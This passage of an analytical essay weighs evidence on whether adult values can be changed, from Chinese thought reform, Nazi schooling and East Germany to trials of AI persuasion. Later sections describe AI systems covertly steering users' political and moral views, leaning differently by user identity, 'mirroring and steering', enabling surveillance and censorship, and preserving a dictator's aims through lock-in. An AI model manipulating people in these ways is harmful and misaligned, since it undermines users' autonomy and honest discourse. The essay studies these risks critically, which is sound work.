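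The third interview distinguishes the two. If people have a baseline, their first and second answers should predict the third equally well, but if they update, the second should predict it better. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 questions. For most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

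That is probably too low. The other 110 people went back to their first answer. If people whose change is temporary are as likely to repeat the new answer as to drop it, then another 110 repeated it by chance, which leaves 37 people who really changed, or 1.6 per cent. But Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting change in less than 1 per cent of people on most questions, and in no more than 5 per cent on any, so the rates would still be small if doubled.

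These questions mostly concern attitudes and habits, and values should be at least as stable. Long-term studies using Schwartz's questionnaires have generally found that adults' priorities, compared with other people's, change little over several years. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, sociologists now broadly agree that lasting change in adulthood is uncommon, although some people change substantially.

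The survey did find exceptions. People who switched political party, started going to church or bought a gun were more likely to stay changed than people who only moved to the left or right in their own minds. A new churchgoer, for example, makes friends who expect to see him next Sunday. Thought reform gave people the same kind of support by making them repeat their new views to a study group every day. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when Americans were constantly arguing about the subject.

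Kiley and Vaisey's method detects only how people change relative to one another, so it would miss the kind of change that a government controlling every school and newspaper is trying to produce. If a campaign moved everybody ten points in the same direction and they stayed there, the model would count this as a change in the average and show no updating.

Four years is also a short time in an adult's life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six much longer panels and argues that the finding of stability conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. Its model allows for both a strong early imprint and later change. Few people go through a major upheaval in any four-year period, so a short study of the general population provides little evidence about those who do.

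### Are the young easier to change?

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults surveyed supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think most changes like this happen because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Public opinion can therefore shift a lot even when few adults change their views.

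If so, people must be forming these views when they are young, and the survey offers some support for this. On 22 questions, how much people updated clearly depended on age. Younger people updated more on most of them, while older people updated more on eight. On questions such as whether most people can be trusted, or whether doctors should let dying patients die, there was no sign of updating after the age of thirty. But on most of the questions where anybody updated, age made no consistent difference.

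Thought reform seems to have followed the same pattern, but more strongly. The zealous converts Lifton described were mostly young, and when Mao tried to revive the revolution's fervour in the late 1960s, he again turned to the young.

A young mind may be easier to change, but a student's situation also made conversion easier. He lived in a dormitory, his career was ahead of him, and the Party would decide who got the good jobs. He had no published work to denounce. A fifty-year-old professor had a reputation, a family and thirty years of work to defend. If these circumstances explain the difference, a forty-year-old whom the Party cut off from his past and offered a new future might have converted as readily as a student.

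### German children under the Nazis

Few governments have tried to change the young on the scale the Nazis did. They rewrote the whole school curriculum around race and made children join the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in the organization's official handbook. One former member recalled taking in the daily instruction at the age of five or six "as naturally as our morning milk."

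In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Voigtländer and Voth measured how much of this remained half a century later, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they answered at least 6 out of 7 on three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

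About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s, who were between six and fifteen when the war ended. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth put the difference between this group and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points. The group's average answers to seven questions about Jews were also more hostile, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

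Germans born in the 1920s also gave more hostile answers on average, but the men were no more likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that the most fanatical boys had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered very heavy losses. They show that places with more antisemitic activity had fewer surviving men from this generation.

People who were already adults when Hitler took power lived under the regime for the same twelve years and heard the same radio broadcasts as those who were at school, yet they were less antisemitic when surveyed later. This is some of the best evidence that age matters, although few of the older group were still alive to answer. It also fits Voigtländer and Voth's view that schools were mainly responsible for the antisemitism of those who grew up under the Nazis. They found that children in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi Party members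 were no more affected than others. They couldn't test schooling in the same way, because every German child went to school.

The effect was stronger where antisemitism already had local support. In places that had given no votes to antisemitic parties before the First World War, growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed antisemites by about 4 percentage points. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply a rise of about 8 points where those parties had won a tenth of the vote.

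Ninety per cent of the 1930s generation were not committed antisemites by this measure, but the schooling may still have worked on them at the time. They had since spent fifty years in countries that condemned Nazism, and some probably hid their views from the interviewer. It is remarkable that a few years of teaching left any measurable trace after so long. But they were children when they were taught, and hatred of one group is narrower than the complete outlook that thought reform was meant to instil.

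### New textbooks in China

The Chinese Communist Party has more recently tried to change teenagers' values. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, one group of provinces at a time. An education ministry document said that schooling should give students "a correct worldview". Students who started senior high school a year apart in the same province could study different textbooks.

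Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used this to isolate the effect of the books. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had left school one to four years earlier. Within each province, they compared students who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones, allowing for nationwide differences between year groups.

The new books made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic, and grow more sceptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy. These attitudes moved by 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share brought round to the government's preferred view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8 per cent, and the rate was above 20 per cent for more than a quarter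 of them.

The students weren't simply repeating exam answers, because those who had specialised in science, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, changed their views about as much as the others on most topics. The students' trust in banks, charities and foreign investors stayed the same, so they hadn't become more trusting in general.

A seven-minute conversation with an AI moved support for British petitions by 0.15 of a standard deviation, about the same effect as three years of new textbooks. But the textbooks' effect was still present years later, while the petition researchers measured theirs within minutes. The textbook study also compared one set of Party textbooks with another, so it did not measure how much political education as a whole influenced students.

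The new books were less successful at changing anything close to a value. The government wanted students to identify more strongly with a China that included all its ethnic groups. Their answers moved slightly in that direction, but the change could have been due to chance. The government also wanted them to care more about the environment, but their answers moved slightly the other way, perhaps because they associated protecting the environment with slower growth. Students who used the new books bought fewer stocks and bonds, but their political activity and their cooperation with ethnic minorities didn't measurably change.

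Many students probably had no firm opinion of how honest Chinese officials were, so they could get one from a textbook, but they had known their own identity since childhood.

### East Germans after 1990

East Germany was a much longer experiment, and it included adults. East and West Germans lived in one country until 1945, spent more than four decades under opposite systems, and then reunified. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare their views on who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care.

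East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say the state should support people. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, put the gap in 1997 at 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the question, after adjusting for income, age, occupation and other factors. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* attributes about a third of the difference to East Germany being poorer and having more to gain from state support, rather than to Communist ideas.

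The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. This suggests that the years they lived under it as adults mattered, as well as their childhoods. People born in 1940 and in 1970 both grew up entirely in the East, so if only childhood mattered, both groups should have differed from their West German contemporaries by about the same amount. Alternatively, the two groups may have been equally different at reunification, and the younger one may have adapted faster in the seven years before the first survey.

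East Germans adapted at first, and the gap between their views and those of West Germans narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about two thirds of this to individuals changing their minds and the rest to generations replacing one another, and they estimated that the gap would close in 20 to 40 years. But it almost stopped closing after 2002. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln added a survey from 2017, they found no significant further convergence in individuals' views, on average. At the rate since 2002, East and West Germans would take another 98 years to agree about support for the sick. The people who were going to adapt may already have done so by 2002, as in the example of the thousand students whom the Party put through successive campaigns.

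Parents also passed these views on. People born in the 1990s to East German parents were more likely to favour the state than those with West German parents, wherever they now lived.

The East German regime had a lasting effect on its citizens' attitudes but did not create the lasting loyalty it wanted. In 1989 they filled the streets and brought it down. They still expected the state to look after people, as four decades of daily life had taught them to, and many West Germans shared that expectation. In 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for the unemployed.

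Migrants offer another test of whether a new society changes people's outlook. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* reports immigrants' answers to the same five questions. In 1997 the answers of Turkish immigrants in West Germany were closer to West Germans' answers than East Germans' were on all five questions, although only slightly on three. Many of the immigrants had lived in the West since the 1960s or 1970s, which would fit gradual adaptation. But people who choose to emigrate differ from those who stay, and nobody had asked these immigrants the questions before they left Turkey.

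### Experiments that changed values

Rokeach thought he could change people's values in less than an hour by making them dissatisfied with themselves. In experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s, he had students rank eighteen values and then showed them how other students had ranked the same values. On average, freedom ranked first and equality much lower. He told them this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited them to compare their own rankings with the averages.

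More than a year later, students who had been through this still ranked equality higher than they had before, while a control group had changed much less. The students who had been through it were also more likely to respond when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, sent them a letter inviting them to join. They didn't know the letter was connected to the experiment.

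In 1979 Rokeach and his colleagues used the method on television. They aired a half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, in one part of Washington state but not in a comparable city. Viewers gave more weight to the values it promoted and later donated more to related causes.

More recent trials have had similar but shorter-lived results. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) reports three experiments with 142 American and Israeli undergraduates. Those who did exercises about the importance of helping others came to value helping more, and in one experiment they were more willing to volunteer. In another, the change lasted at least four weeks.

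Rokeach's method resembled a mild struggle session in that both confronted people with a gap between how they saw themselves and how they behaved. The prisoner who remembered his annoyance at finding a starved man on a doorstep had the same sort of shock as a student who noticed that he had ranked equality eleventh. But the students, like nearly everyone around them, already believed in equality, and Rokeach got them to take it more seriously. Getting them to give up freedom for the sake of a government they disliked would have been a different task, and no ethics committee would approve a serious attempt.

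Nearly all the participants in these laboratory experiments were also students. Lifton's informants saw the most conversions at that age, so the results are weak evidence about fifty-year-olds.

### What AI has changed besides policy opinions

An AI could easily run a confrontation like Rokeach's by asking someone what matters to him, comparing his answer with what he has done and asking him to explain the difference. The nearest experiment so far concerns intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists have usually treated this as a stable trait. A five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp had both failed to raise it measurably.

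Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 400 American adults each talk with GPT-4.1 for twelve minutes. Half of them discussed intellectual humility in three four-minute stages. They explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to situations the AI described, and then came up with their own examples. The AI replied in 20 to 40 words and always ended with a question. The other half talked to it about firefighters, the healthcare system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

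Participants rated themselves on six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", on a seven-point scale. The first group's average rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's, or 0.46 standard deviations of the individual changes. The difference was still 0.19 points two weeks later among the 346 people who completed all three surveys.

Individual changes varied a lot around the average. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that a score had to rise by about 0.78 points for them to be confident that the change wasn't just noise in the questionnaire. Scores rose that much for 14.5 per cent of the first group and 4.5 per cent of the control group, so the conversation made a clear difference to about one person in ten.

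The effect didn't fade at all in two weeks, which is surprising because most effects of AI persuasion fade quickly. Perhaps people remember a way of thinking longer than an argument, especially if they had to invent examples of it themselves. But participants had also spent twelve minutes learning that humble people are admirable just before they answered questions about how humble they were. Some may have learned which answers sounded good and remembered them two weeks later. Nobody checked whether participants had become quicker to admit a mistake. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they measured only self-reports, and say that psychologists have yet to develop a good behavioural test.

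Thought reform also began by making people doubt their own judgment, but then required them to be certain about the Party's. An AI that made people more willing to revise their beliefs might make them more open to a new doctrine, but they would also be more willing to abandon it when they heard a good argument against it.

In the small Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot also changed how immoral people thought certain acts were, and the change lasted two weeks. But someone who comes to judge a manager less harshly for promoting a relative may care about fairness as much as before. That person may have accepted that the relative needed the job, just as the student with the landlord uncle accepted a new fact about the tenants. Evidence that people cared less about fairness itself would have to include changes in how they judged cheating in exams, unequal pay and other things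 the chatbot had never mentioned.

The chatbot delusions come closer to a change in a person's whole outlook, but many of the people affected were ill or isolated. No published trial has tried to use AI to replace the main values of a representative group of adults.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has offered a general reason to expect attempts at mass conversion to fail. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that people are much less gullible than most of us think. Communication can evolve only if listeners gain from it on average. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until they no longer benefited from listening. So people developed ways to check what they hear. They compare it with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at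 heart.

Mercier argued that exhausting a person should make him less likely to accept new ideas, contrary to the popular belief that brainwashing works by wearing down his defences. It takes mental effort to see why a surprising claim might be true, and someone too tired to make that effort will fall back on what he already believes. As evidence, Mercier cited how few prisoners the Chinese converted in Korea. If he is right, keeping Vincent awake for eight days helped extract a confession but made his mind harder to change.

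Mercier argued that people seldom act on the absurd things they believe. In 2016 a rumour spread that powerful Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man took a rifle there to free the children. Most other believers did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, though people who are certain that children are in danger usually do more. On this view, the conspiracy theories that AI made more believable to participants in experiments were mostly beliefs that people seldom act on. The participants became little or no more willing to post about the theories, which fits this view.

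Nazi indoctrination worked best where local people already disliked Jews, as he would predict. But it also worked to some extent in places where antisemitic parties had won no votes. Children have few beliefs of their own to check their lessons against, and they are usually right to trust their teachers.

An adult's checks can also fail when someone else controls the information he checks claims against. If every newspaper, neighbour and AI assistant tells him that the harvest was excellent, he can reasonably believe it. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when a partner was making more false claims, even though their partners had no control over what else they read. Hunger may still lead him to reject a false claim about the harvest, but he has no such direct experience to check claims about American intentions or the laws of history.

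Mercier's argument also applies mainly to ideas that would harm the person who accepts them. For a student in 1951, becoming a sincere Communist might bring a good job, the respect of his classmates and an end to the strain of pretending, so he had little reason to guard against it. The missionaries would have lost their faith, their friends and their purpose in life by converting, and hardly any of them did. A government that controls who gets jobs and housing can reward people for accepting its ideology, but people may only profess it, because that usually brings the same rewards.

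Finally, even if Mercier is right about most adults, many people could still be open to a new outlook. If the share is 4 per cent, as Barker's figures for the Moonies might suggest, a country of a hundred million adults contains four million such people, and AI could make them easy to find.

### What stability can and cannot show

Adults' weight and height usually change little from one year to the next, so a survey of well-fed people would show both to be very stable. In a famine, everyone would lose weight, but no adult would become much shorter. We couldn't have predicted this difference from the survey, because nobody in it had gone hungry.

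Kiley and Vaisey's survey has the same limitation. It shows that ordinary American life rarely causes lasting changes in adults' opinions, but not whether three years of captivity, a revolution or a constant AI companion would. It is therefore poor evidence of a psychological limit on how far adults' values can change.

The idea that people usually return to a baseline is much more useful for predicting what happens when the pressure ends. If it is right, a prisoner who goes back to his old country, friends and newspapers should drift back towards his old views. Most of the Westerners did, and most of the effect in the AI trials also faded.

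The extreme cases suggest that the limit depends on the person and on what the persuader wants. East Germans kept some of Communism's assumptions about the state but little loyalty to the regime. The prison at Fushun changed many Japanese soldiers' view of the war but not Huang Wei's loyalty to the Nationalists. It seems much easier to get adults to weigh their existing values differently, or apply them to new facts, than to make them care about something that had never mattered to them.

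None of these cases establishes the maximum share of adults whose values can be changed. East Germans could watch West German television, and the Fushun prisoners went home after six years in Chinese custody. More complete control might have changed more people, but there is no good evidence of how many.

The stability of adult values would also protect a successful conversion. A Chinese student who became a sincere Communist at nineteen would have a settled outlook by fifty, and would resist attempts to change it just as his professors had resisted the Party. Many of the Germans who had learned to hate Jews at school still hated them when interviewed between the ages of 57 and 76, after half a century of hearing that it was wrong.

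## The argument that AI would make thought reform work, premise by premise

Those Germans learned their hatred as children. To show that AI could give adults convictions that last as long, someone would have to defend several separate claims:

1. Past programmes converted few people because they ran short of skilled labour, control over people's surroundings, and time.
2. AI supplies what they lacked.
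3. Some government or movement is able and willing to supply whatever AI can't.
4. No psychological ceiling would stop a programme with all of this from converting most people.
5. Therefore, AI would let such a government or movement convert most of the people it chose to.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent.

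### Did scarcity cause the failures?

The prisons are the main problem for premise 1. Eight men worked on Vincent in a locked room, and three cadres took a special interest in Hu at his university, but neither became a lasting convert. A defender can reply that Vincent was separated from his new companions when he was put on a ship, whereas the Fushun veterans stayed together and kept their beliefs. The premise is much stronger for villages and offices, where few people got so much attention.

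Some governments also defined their enemies by ancestry, which ruled out conversion. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that an aristocrat cannot choose to have working-class parents and a Jew could not choose to be an Aryan. Governments that cared about ancestry imprisoned or killed these people, and better persuaders would not have changed that. China was unusual, at least in theory, because Mao believed that people of any class could learn the right attitudes.

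### What AI supplies and what stays scarce

AI can supply unlimited arguments, but not a locked door or a cellmate who has been through thought reform. Defenders of premise 2 can answer that most of the Party's effort went into talk, and that software also makes surveillance cheaper. How much this helps depends on whether persuasion and control are what economists call complements, which are useful only together, or substitutes, which can replace each other.

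Suppose a city's programme needs both skilled conversation and a supervised place, where the organisers choose who the person spends time with, for every conversion. Each year it has enough conversation for 100 conversions and enough places for 150, so it can convert 100 people. If AI multiplies the supply of conversation by a hundred, there is enough for 10,000 conversions, but the programme can convert only 150 people because the number of places hasn't changed.

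If either input could convert people by itself, the total would instead rise from 250 to 10,150. In the middle row of the table, the total is the square root of the two supplies multiplied together. In this case, each input makes the other more useful, but plenty of one partly makes up for a lack of the other.

| How the inputs combine | Conversions before AI | Conversions after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
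| Complements | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Partial substitutes | 122 | 1,225 | 10 times |
| Substitutes | 250 | 10,150 | 41 times |

A psychological limit on how many people can be converted would cap the total in every row. If only 120 of the people within the city's reach could be converted at all, no total could exceed 120.

The evidence mostly suggests that the elements of thought reform are complements rather than substitutes. Kalla's concealed chatbot had eight weeks with its users but couldn't make them discuss economic policy, and it hardly changed their views. Schein's grafted converts had heard years of argument but lost their new beliefs when their surroundings changed. The best evidence for some substitution comes from the Moonies, who kept members through friendship and communal living without locking them in, though only a few of Barker's workshop guests stayed.

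### Who would supply the rest?

A government willing to attempt thought reform is easy to find. China, for example, sent more than a million officials to stay in homes in Xinjiang. AI companies could refuse to help, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they could gain a lot of power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But a government can download an open model and train it to persuade.

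A better objection is that rivals will have persuasive AI too, and that a rebuttal is no harder to produce than the original argument. Daniel Kokotajlo considered this in *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), an essay he labelled as speculation. He thought that equal access might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but that access would not be equal, because bigger ideologies have more money and more data on their followers and so can build better tools. He expected ideologies to become fewer, more powerful and harder to talk people out of. A government that controls every AI service in the country can also block rebuttals.

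### Would a ceiling stop it?

Premise 4 says that most people could be converted. The usual objection is that surveys show adults' values rarely change. Defenders of the premise can reply that these surveys cover only ordinary life, so they don't prove that there is a limit to how much values can change. But no past programme comes close to showing that most people could be converted. East Germany controlled all the schools for four decades and only managed to instil a belief in generous pensions.

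East Germans could compare the government's claims with West German television and with what they saw in their own shops, so a more eloquent government probably would not have won their loyalty.

Premise 4 is much easier to defend if it is weakened to the claim that some people who could be converted have so far been out of reach. The argument then shows that AI could produce many more converts than past programmes did, but not that it could convert most people.

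A low ceiling would therefore be some comfort, but it wouldn't remove the danger, because a government can get much of what it wants from people it hasn't converted.

### Obedience without belief

Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He thinks most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A government that only wanted to stay in power could skip this attempt to change people, which is also what thought reform did badly.

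AI is already useful for obtaining compliance. It can read messages, detect who has stopped attending meetings, and identify whom to punish. It can also get people to act without first changing their opinions, as it often did in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Obedience might not be enough, because in Kuran's model a few open critics can set off a sudden collapse, but only if others hear them. In the study group of ten, the other seven would have stayed silent if software had deleted the first critic's message before anyone read it.

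The government would still depend on its police and soldiers, who may be pretending too. In East Germany in 1989, armed guards let the crowds through. AI could reduce this risk by doing more of the enforcement, so that the government needed the loyalty of fewer people and conversion mattered mainly for them.

### Who takes over from the founder

Caplan counts the next leaders among those few. Hitler's government fell because it lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China both became milder after their most ruthless leaders died. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* quotes a reader's summary of Caplan's explanation for the fall of communism, which is that Soviet rulers after Stalin lost their nerve, ending with Gorbachev. In an earlier summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn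 from freer countries or fall behind them, but that what these leaders learn demoralises them. He concludes that the most dangerous technology would be anything that helped solve the problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

Thought reform looks more useful here. A method that converts one person in twenty-five is a poor way to govern a country, but it could produce forty true believers from a thousand young officials. The leader would then have to find them among hundreds of ambitious pretenders, and the lie detectors tested so far aren't nearly good enough for that. Long service may not identify them either, since Gorbachev had been in the Party for more than thirty years when he became Soviet leader.

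Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a different solution in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). An AI as capable as a human could store a founder's aims digitally, and copies of it could check one another for errors. It wouldn't grow old or change its aims after seeing another country. They argue that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer. This would give a dictator a faithful successor without converting anybody. But somebody would first have to build an AI that reliably keeps the aims it was given, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

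### A small push on millions of people

An effect that is trivial for each person can still decide a vote. Suppose 30 million people vote in a referendum and one side is on course to win by 240,000 votes. The result reverses if 120,001 of that side's voters switch. Kalla's concealed chatbot shifted answers to a two-choice question by about 1 percentage point. If all 15.1 million people on the leading side used a similar chatbot and one in a hundred switched, about 151,000 votes would move, enough to reverse the result. If only half of them used it, the result would stand.

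Open persuasion has a larger effect on the people it reaches. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked to an AI that favoured Kamala Harris. After about six minutes they had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But political advertisements have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which they moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

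Fading matters less in an election than in thought reform, because opinions have to stay changed only until polling day. The winners can then change the law, appoint judges or buy up television stations. It would also be hard to catch anyone swaying an election this way, because an ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would miss a 1-point shift.

But small effects decide only questions that are already close, and the other side may be using AI too. A push of this size couldn't have made Chinese landlords welcome land reform. It would be most dangerous if one company or government ran the assistant that nearly everyone used, because the push would go in one direction and nobody else could match it.

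### Teaching children instead of converting adults

A patient government could focus on children instead of adults, because children have fewer settled views to overcome. The Nazi and Chinese school reforms both had measurable effects on pupils' views, even though they relied on ordinary teachers and textbooks. A teacher with forty pupils can't find out what each of them privately doubts.

An AI tutor could question every child every day. At one hour a day, 190 days a year, it would spend 2,280 hours with a pupil over twelve years of school, nearly twice as long as a course at a revolutionary university. The tutoring would not take engineers away from their work, because the pupils would be children who were already in school. The tutor would also never give a sceptical answer after class, as a human teacher might.

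In 2021, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, sketched several futures for AI persuasion. In her pessimistic one, schools in authoritarian countries use AI tutors designed to instil an ideology, and long-running studies show which methods work best. In the future she thought most likely, the tutors are not much better at indoctrination than existing schools, although teaching students individually and removing dissenting teachers help a little.

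No long-term trials have settled the question. The new Chinese textbooks changed some attitudes but had little effect on national identity, which children also learn about at home. An AI tutor would also have to compete with parents and friends. It might do better by identifying which pupils were repeating their parents' opinions, or it might just teach those pupils to hide them.

The method is also slow. If tutors started with six-year-olds today, they would need about forty years to have taught half of all adults. The government would have to teach the same doctrine throughout. The Chinese Communist Party didn't manage that between 1950 and 1990, when it went from abolishing private business to encouraging it.

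### Capturing moral reflection

People can also lose control of their values without a government trying to change them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it would be a mistake to give powerful AI fixed aims now, because we may be as wrong about some moral questions as our ancestors were about slavery. They suggest people first spend a long time working out what they value, with AI helping them find facts, arguments and inconsistencies. AI would then pursue whatever aims they settled on.

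This proposal is sensible, but it removes most of the obstacles that thought reform faced. The participants want to talk to the AI, so nobody has to capture their attention. They have come to have their minds changed, so they aren't resisting, and they have promised to act on the result. The computer engineer Wei Dai, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, worries that better tools for argument will leave people unable to join a discussion "without risking their object-level values being hijacked."

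The AI wouldn't need to convert anyone. Suppose 1,001 people vote on twenty moral questions, and without AI each person would be equally likely to vote either way. The AI leans slightly towards one answer on each question, which raises the chance that a person votes for it from 50 to 55 per cent. On average, each person votes for the AI's answer on eleven questions instead of ten. Nobody could notice this in their own votes, but the AI's answer now has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning each vote and a more than 98 per cent chance of winning all twenty. Without the AI, the chance of that set of results would have been about one in a million.

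The example assumes that opinion is evenly divided and that people vote independently. If 60 per cent had opposed the AI's answer, a 5-point push would not have changed the result. But opinion may well be close to evenly divided on questions that people have hardly considered, such as what we would owe to digital minds. Each decision can also become a starting point for the next discussion, so the push can still have an effect after people have forgotten the argument behind it.

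Such a lean could go unnoticed in several ways. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that selected facts and built-in assumptions can add up to a lot of influence. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, describe "mirroring and steering", in which a model imitates a person's writing style and suggests sentences that feel like the person's own. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and careful reflection depends on arguing back.

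Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a finding that people rate ordinary helpful conversations lower than ones that risk moving them towards false beliefs or actions that conflict with their values.

The direct evidence for unnoticed influence is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that a model's ordinary political lean had no detectable effect on users, with enough precision to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered important. Models did change people's positions when explicitly instructed to argue for a side. Kalla's result also suggests that hidden influence is weak when people already have an opinion. But in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, specialists making technical choices usually followed the AI's hidden preference. Moral reflection could resemble either case, depending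 on how firm people's views already are.

An assistant could also lean in different directions for different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations in which otherwise identical users revealed different political identities before asking the same question. The systems' political biases depended on who was asking, which a real user could not see. This would probably leave each side surer of what it already thought instead of pushing everyone towards the same answer, and so defeat the purpose of reflecting together.

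The organisers could look for a lean by giving separate groups AIs from different developers and some groups no AI. A consistent 5-point difference over twenty questions would be easy to detect with a thousand people in each group. The groups without AI are essential because developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share a lean. But a difference wouldn't show which group was right. The people with AI might have voted differently because they had heard better arguments.

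### Forecasts and what has happened since

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Three years later, Elon Musk wrote that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, or persuade them in a single encounter, and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli, who quotes both, accepts that AI has become superhuman at persuasion in experiments, but sees no sign of it in elections or on social media.

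Part of his evidence is OpenAI's first report, in 2024, on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and many wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else replied. But those posts came from older models, and conversation is more persuasive than posts. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

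Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast was more modest than Altman's. He expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve slowly together, leaving societies noticeably but not massively worse at reasoning. The tools have improved quickly. In under six years, they went from GPT-3 to models that beat champion debaters. He seems to have been right about defences, since an AI can rebut another AI and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that a little preparation helps. Nobody has shown whether AI persuasion has made societies reason worse.

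Barnes thought that lack of time with each person was the main limit on persuasion, and that friends and partners influence people far more than advertisements do. She thought it plausible that within five to ten years, an AI companion could affect someone's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner. Five years later, AI companions are common and can spend plenty of time with each user, but no experiment has compared their influence with a partner's. She also guessed that persuasion was about a tenth as dangerous as AI systems that pursue their own goals.

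None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much better persuasion can get, but the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues offer a clue. The AI beat the coached debaters by making more claims. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If every doubling in the number of claims has the same effect, each one adds about 2.6 points. To gain another 2.6, the AI would have to make 74 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 11 seconds. People can't read much faster than that, so this advantage can't grow much further.

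A much more capable system might find other advantages. Kokotajlo argued that persuasion could improve a lot because no human has ever been able to study millions of conversations and see which approach worked on which kind of person. The trials give this idea limited support. Training a small model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its persuasive effect by half, but personal information added very little. A stronger system might also work over months, introduce people to one another, or wait until someone had lost a job, and a 14-minute conversation between strangers can't test any of these.

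Some obstacles don't depend on the persuader's skill. People can close the app, and they can see for themselves that the shops are empty. Cleverer arguments might overcome other obstacles, and researchers could test for this by repeating the slowed-down contest with each new generation of models. In 2026 the AI and the coached debaters tied at human speed. If later models start to win at that speed, they will have become better at choosing what to say.
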